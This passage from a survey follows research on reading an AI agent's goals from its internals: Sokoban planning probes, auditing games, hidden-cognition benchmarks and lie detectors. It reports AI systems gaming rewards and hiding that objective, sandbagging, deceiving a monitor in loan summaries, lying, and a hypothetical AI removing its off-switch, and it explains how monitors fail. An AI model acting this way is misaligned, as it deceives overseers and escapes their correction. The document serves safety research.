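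He also came to doubt that every network had an objective to isolate. A network might contain only a pointer to something in its environment, or a collection of habits that different situations trigger. Turner commented that agents were unlikely to internalise a single objective, and that simple habits should be enough for most small networks.

A later project had more success with the weights. A participant in MATS, the programme in which Colognese had developed his spring argument, trained a network of about 5 million weights for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Probes could predict the agent's next achievement or the next item it would collect, but probes on the raw observations did about as well. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors failed.

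The researcher then retrained the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, while penalising large changes to the weights. Copying only the most-changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of them, into the original agent was enough for it to match the retrained agent on the new reward. The researcher took this to mean that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals and no general planner that could be given a new one. The project found no plan, no value estimate, and no explicit target in the activations, but a small part of the weights strongly influenced which goal the agent pursued.

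Another small project trained an agent on a 4x4 grid to collect either a blue key or a purple key, switching the rewarded key after each short period of training. By the end of each period, the agent usually earned an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95, out of a maximum near 1. It couldn't have learned either task from scratch that quickly, which suggests it kept some structure useful for both. The researcher suspected a separate goal representation but had not yet looked for one, so the evidence is only behavioural.

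### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have found much clearer structure in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game. Its network runs its calculations three times before each move.

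The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw observation. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes the agent changed which target it planned to use for a box. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

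To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and to start the agent, or a box, along the long route. They counted a trial as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

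| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers found a plan, which comes close to what Colognese's overseer needs. Someone reading the plan could often tell, before the agent moved, which box would go to which target. But the agent's overall goal was always to get boxes onto targets, so the experiment doesn't show where that goal is stored or how to replace it.

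Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism in a network of the same kind. They found that individual channels represent planned movements in particular directions, so they could read the plan without probes. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing what these had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't due only to the number of channels erased.

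The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along the route and erase it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Editing the channels for box movement made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for an earlier probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the differences to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

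Eight of the remaining channels mostly hold the locations of targets, and some also represent boxes or the agent. They count as target information in Colognese's sense because some of them help stop a route when it reaches a target. Erasing them has little effect, but the network can recompute the targets' locations from the current picture, so the channels may still be important.

The team also sees something like a value estimate in the path channels. Targets raise the activations along a route, obstacles lower them, and the network uses these activations to choose between routes. But the agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, and the activations don't reflect this penalty. The agent usually prefers shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The network therefore has no variable for this preference that an overseer could read, even though the preference affects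 what the agent does.

The team concludes that the network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimiser that training produces. The evidence that the network searches for plans is strong. It is less clear whether it has an objective in Hubinger's sense, because the same activations serve as both the plan and its score, and nobody has isolated a separate criterion like the evaluation function in Colognese's planner.

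### A language model on a grid

Researchers are now asking the same questions about agents built from language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, text maps of grids from 7x7 to 15x15 squares and asked it to reach a goal square. They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11x11 grids, a small neural network labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. This fits Belrose's point that a probe's score depends on what the probe can extract.

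The neural-network probe recognised the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess was on average less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids. The model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong for the real grid, 57.9% were right for the reconstructed one, so some of the model's mistakes may come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from pursuing a different target.

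Other probes tested for a plan. The best of them predicted the model's next move 66.5% of the time using activations from after it had reasoned, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. The best result for predicting five moves in a row was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Arghal and colleagues' probes found an approximate target location and part of a short plan, but the researchers couldn't show that the model used these representations. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action.

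The model's behaviour also showed that the goal in the instructions wasn't the only influence on it. When the researchers left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An overseer who checked only for the goal square would have missed the key's influence.

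## The problems the agenda left open, and what later work has found

Colognese mentions some open problems in the conclusion and footnotes of his October post, and others in companion posts, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They concern what form target information takes in real networks, how to tell it from other information, how to put it in the overseer's terms, how to judge the target, and how to test a detector. Most of the later evidence comes from language models.

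### A target inside a language model

Colognese concludes the October post by saying he wants to explore "what shape Internal Target Information takes within agents". In his February 2024 notes, he guesses, based on the thermostat and the planner, that the information will be spread across many weights and activations but localised enough for a single process to use it in turning facts about the world into actions.

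In 2025 Anthropic researchers found a small example in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote any of a line of verse, it already had activations for possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit". The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could have chosen a rhyme only at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

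This result fits Colognese's definition well, because the information existed before the outcome and changing it changed the words leading to that outcome. But the target was a single word a few tokens away. The experiment doesn't show whether a model has an aim that lasts through a long task, or where such an aim might be stored.

### Goals and beliefs

The two properties that Colognese and Jose propose for objectives don't distinguish objectives from other information the agent uses. In *High-level interpretability*, they hoped to find a list of necessary and sufficient properties. An overseer could then rule out anything that lacks a necessary property and identify an objective by finding a sufficient one.

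In Colognese and Jose's example, an AI that wants to remove its off-switch needs to know where the switch is and how people guard it. They suggest changing these facts in the AI's input and checking whether the part of the network that holds its objective responds. But an AI that wants to protect the switch would need the same facts, so the overseer has to find out what the AI is using them for.

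The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An AI may believe that a war has broken out, or it may have war as a goal. An overseer can't tell which from a tool that detects only the concept of war. In Colognese's planner, the overseer could tell from the separate evaluation function, but nobody has isolated such a function, even in the Sokoban networks.

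### Putting the target in the overseer's terms

A footnote to the October post leaves how to extract target information to "a future post". The February notes propose training a probe to predict, from the agent's internals, the outcome that the agent will bring about, described in the overseer's terms. In a maze, the probe might learn that the mouse ends up wherever the cheese is, regardless of the gem. The overseer could then check which of the agent's variables the probe relies on, and these would be good candidates for the target information.

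Colognese concedes that an already deceptive agent would defeat this probe, but the probe may also fail with an honest agent. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. In some of these sequences, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video looks fine. To predict that video, the AI must have worked out that the tampering would happen.

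To get at this knowledge, developers could add a "reporter", which answers questions using the AI's internal computations. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator converts what the AI has worked out into human concepts. If the AI represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and reports that it is in the vault or in a robber's pack.
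- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

Both give the same answers on every training case that people have labelled correctly, so developers can't tell from good training scores which one they have. If people make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes. When a theft is too clever for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

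Colognese's probe could go wrong in the same way. Because the overseer supplies the descriptions of outcomes, the probe may learn to predict what the overseer would believe had happened. Colognese and Jose hoped that reading an AI's objectives could substitute for solving the whole problem, since objectives are only a small part of what the AI knows. This narrows the problem, but the overseer still can't tell from a probe's score on easy cases whether it reports the AI's objectives or predicts the overseer's beliefs.

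If translation fails, the overseer can still watch the target information for changes. Colognese and Jose compare this to mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model's output has unusual internal causes. According to the February notes, the information must keep its structure while its content changes.

The overseer also needs a period during which it knows that the agent was pursuing a good target. If the agent was deceptive all along, the overseer will take the deception to be normal, and only a later change could raise an alarm. There may be many false alarms, because some target information changes all the time, such as the cheese's location, which is different in every maze. The method is still under study. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists it as an optional part of the programme at the Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

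### Judging the target

An overseer that can read the target must still judge it correctly, a problem Colognese set aside in the October post. He promised a later post on it, but his three posts of 2024 are all about detection. He also posted a question about potential alignment targets for a sovereign superintelligent AI (one that acts without human oversight), that is, what people should want such an AI to pursue.

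Colognese's fullest discussion of how to judge a target is still *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, from spring 2023. He writes that judging a target may be hard because the agent may represent its objective in an alien way, and because even a readable objective may leave out things the overseer cares about. For instance, an agent's target might include a finished factory but not the river the factory will pollute.

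Colognese suggests that the overseer could use a predictive model, possibly the agent's own, to turn the objective into a description of the outcome. But a prediction can look good and be incomplete. His example is a video of happy people that doesn't show that someone has forced them to look happy. This is the diamond problem again, and Colognese says a solution to it would help.

### Tests for hidden cognition

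In *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* (2024), Colognese proposed a way to test detectors of hidden cognition. He defined hidden cognition as computation whose results an overseer couldn't have predicted from behaviour. This definition covers much of the ordinary computation inside a language model, but he worries about cases where an AI plans something harmful while appearing to do its job.

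Colognese's benchmark uses two sets of models that appear to perform the same task. The models in one set also perform a concealed task, which produces an outcome later. The detector receives an unlabelled model and must identify which set it belongs to before that outcome occurs. He suggests the rules might forbid training the detector on similar models, because an overseer may have no earlier examples of the deception it is looking for.

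As a harmless stand-in for a concealed task, he proposes instructing a chatbot to end each answer with a related animal fact. If asked what causes rainbows, it explains how water droplets bend light, then adds that butterflies can see ultraviolet. A reader would not expect the butterfly fact from the explanation alone. But the model may not represent butterflies internally until it starts writing the fact, in which case there would be nothing to detect while it writes the explanation. The rhyme experiment shows that a model can choose a word in advance, but not that it would do so in this task.

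*Anomalous Concept Detection for Detecting Hidden Cognition* (2024) proposes a detector for this test. If an AI booking a holiday uses concepts related to bioweapons, an overseer should be suspicious. Colognese would identify the AI's concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people or other AIs can try to label. A second AI would compare the active features with the visible task and flag any that seemed out of place.

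In the animal test, Colognese expected animal features to appear by the first token of the fact. They might appear only because the instruction mentions animals, so he suggested removing them and checking whether the fact disappears too. He never ran the test. The largest open model with sparse autoencoders that he knew of was GPT-2-small, which has 117 million weights and seemed too small to follow the instruction. Even the much larger Llama 2 7B Chat did not follow it reliably.

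Colognese lists several limits of the method. An AI that protects people from bioweapons has good reason to think about them, so a suspicious concept may have an innocent explanation. An AI may also use concepts that people don't have, and checking all of them could take a lot of computation. If developers train an AI to avoid anomalous concepts, it may learn to pursue a hidden task using only ordinary ones, much as the AI in Soares's story evades review by thinking about an abstract graph. Colognese concludes that the method will probably fail against sufficiently capable deceptive models, though it might help with systems at or below human level.

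A commenter on the benchmark post suggested another experiment, in which researchers would train a model to solve packing puzzles with about ten items and train a probe to read the solution from its activations. They would then train the model to refuse such puzzles and check whether the probe still worked. If it did, the model would still be computing the solution even though it refused to give it.

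Another commenter warned that the probe might be reading something that merely correlates with the solution. The first commenter replied that this matters less when the solution is hard to compute. A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it reliably produces the answer, the model must have done nearly all the computation. This argument is good when the problem is hard, but it can't show that the model uses the answer to choose what it does next.

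### Auditing games

In November 2022, Colognese had proposed a more demanding test called an auditing game, in which a red team prepares models and a blue team uses its interpretability method to find some property of them. A judge makes sure the blue team doesn't win by other means, such as watching how the models behave. If the blue team succeeds, the red team designs a harder test. The red team might train several networks to seek different objects in a maze, or train one chess program to capture the king and another to capture the queen. Evan Hubinger's earlier proposal, *Automating Auditing*, described an auditing game for language models and drew on the ideas of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah.

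Colognese pointed out that for a fair test, the red team must know which models have the property, but nobody can check this without the tools that the game is supposed to test. The red team can often infer from a model's behaviour that it has the property. It is harder to be sure that a model lacks it, because even a program that plays random chess moves might be planning internally.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a game in which the red team had trained the hidden objective into the model itself. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught a language model about exploitable errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They held back five others, and the model exploited errors that this training had never rewarded. This is evidence that it had learned a general objective, not only how to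 exploit those 47 errors. The model readily admitted that it was seeking high scores, so the researchers also trained it to conceal this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, attacks that provoked revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The team that failed had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data.

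This is the closest thing to a success for Colognese's overseer in a language model, because people found a concealed aim they hadn't known about. But the game didn't hold the teams to a single method, so it doesn't show how well they would have done with the model's internals alone. The red team also knew what it had trained the model to do, and nobody would have that knowledge about a naturally deceptive model.

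A later game tested whether auditors could catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), further training could bring out abilities that a model was hiding. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as a sign of sandbagging would wrongly accuse some of them. For now, the researchers recommend such training as a way to remove possible sandbagging, and they call for more work on detecting it.

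### The shortage of verified examples

The difficulty Colognese described in 2022 has become a central objection to deception detectors. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically causing a false belief in someone to achieve something. To apply the label, researchers have to know what a model believes and is trying to do.

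Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex even when it looks like a strategy. An opossum that plays dead is probably not thinking about what its predator believes, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. A detector of strategic deception should respond only in the first case, and the summaries alone don't show which case applies.

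Role-play causes a similar problem. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark that xAI uses in its risk management framework, the model is a secret service agent who must answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model what job the writer of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher. If the model thinks it is writing fiction for a researcher, it may not intend to deceive anyone.

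A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity, but after the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. A Gemini model that calls itself Qwen may therefore be mistaken rather than lying. If so, a test that counts its answer as a lie would wrongly mark down a detector that classifies the answer as honest.

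One way around these problems is to look at a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label of deception is fairly secure. Smith and colleagues think this method is useful with current models, but it provides no examples of deception that a model doesn't write down. A detector could pass every such test by responding to written plans and still miss the hidden cognition Colognese wanted to find.

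Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to supply better examples in *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that many existing models trained to lie didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 new ones, checked their hidden beliefs in the chain of thought, and showed that these beliefs carried over to new tasks. They also built a set of prompts that give ordinary models various motives to lie.

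They tested four detectors: a judge that reads the chain of thought, a classifier that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, and two probes on activations. When 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights were prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The probes and the classifier did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

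Cooney and colleagues note that the judge's result is partly an artefact, because they selected models whose beliefs were readable in the chain of thought. The drop in the other detectors' scores is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that success with models that lie on instruction doesn't reliably predict success with models that have learned to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

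### How much an overseer can rely on internals

Neel Nanda, who wrote the 2025 paper with Smith and Chughtai, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Much like Colognese, he reasoned that a sophisticated AI could fake its behaviour, but that faking its internal processes seemed much harder. Nanda now thinks that interpretability can't meet this standard of reliability either. Interpretability tools make errors even when a model isn't trying to hide anything, and networks store many features in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate.

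Nanda doubts that either approach will protect against superintelligence with high reliability, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee. He recommends combining the two approaches, because a detector that reads internals may catch cases that behavioural tests miss.

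Colognese's agenda allowed for the negative result that detecting target information is too difficult, but nobody has yet shown this. Cooney and colleagues' results concern the detectors of 2026, which they tested on lies. Lies are easier to define than targets, and an agent can pursue a bad target without saying anything false.

Even a reliable detector might not lead to action. In Colognese's model, the overseer shuts the agent down after reading a bad target, but in a company somebody would have to persuade other people to withdraw a valuable product. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to be enough. If a probe indicates that an action will have terrible consequences, but nobody can understand how even after an explanation, the post predicts that the people in charge won't take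 costly measures, however good the probe's record.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for such detectors. They could help researchers find an input on which the AI does something plainly bad, and that behavior would then serve as the evidence. Researchers would have to be careful, because a sufficiently determined search might make any model look misaligned. Staff who trust the detector could take extra precautions with the AI. A company could also commit in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on certain readings, so that nobody would need persuading during a crisis.

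Redwood also suggests that researchers could test ways of removing misalignment by checking them against a detector, or even by training against it, if the detector is robust enough. A commenter doubted that any detector could be robust enough, since training against it would probably produce misalignment that it can no longer detect. Colognese had the same worry about anomalous concepts. An overseer who trains an agent against a detector would need another way to check that the bad target is gone.
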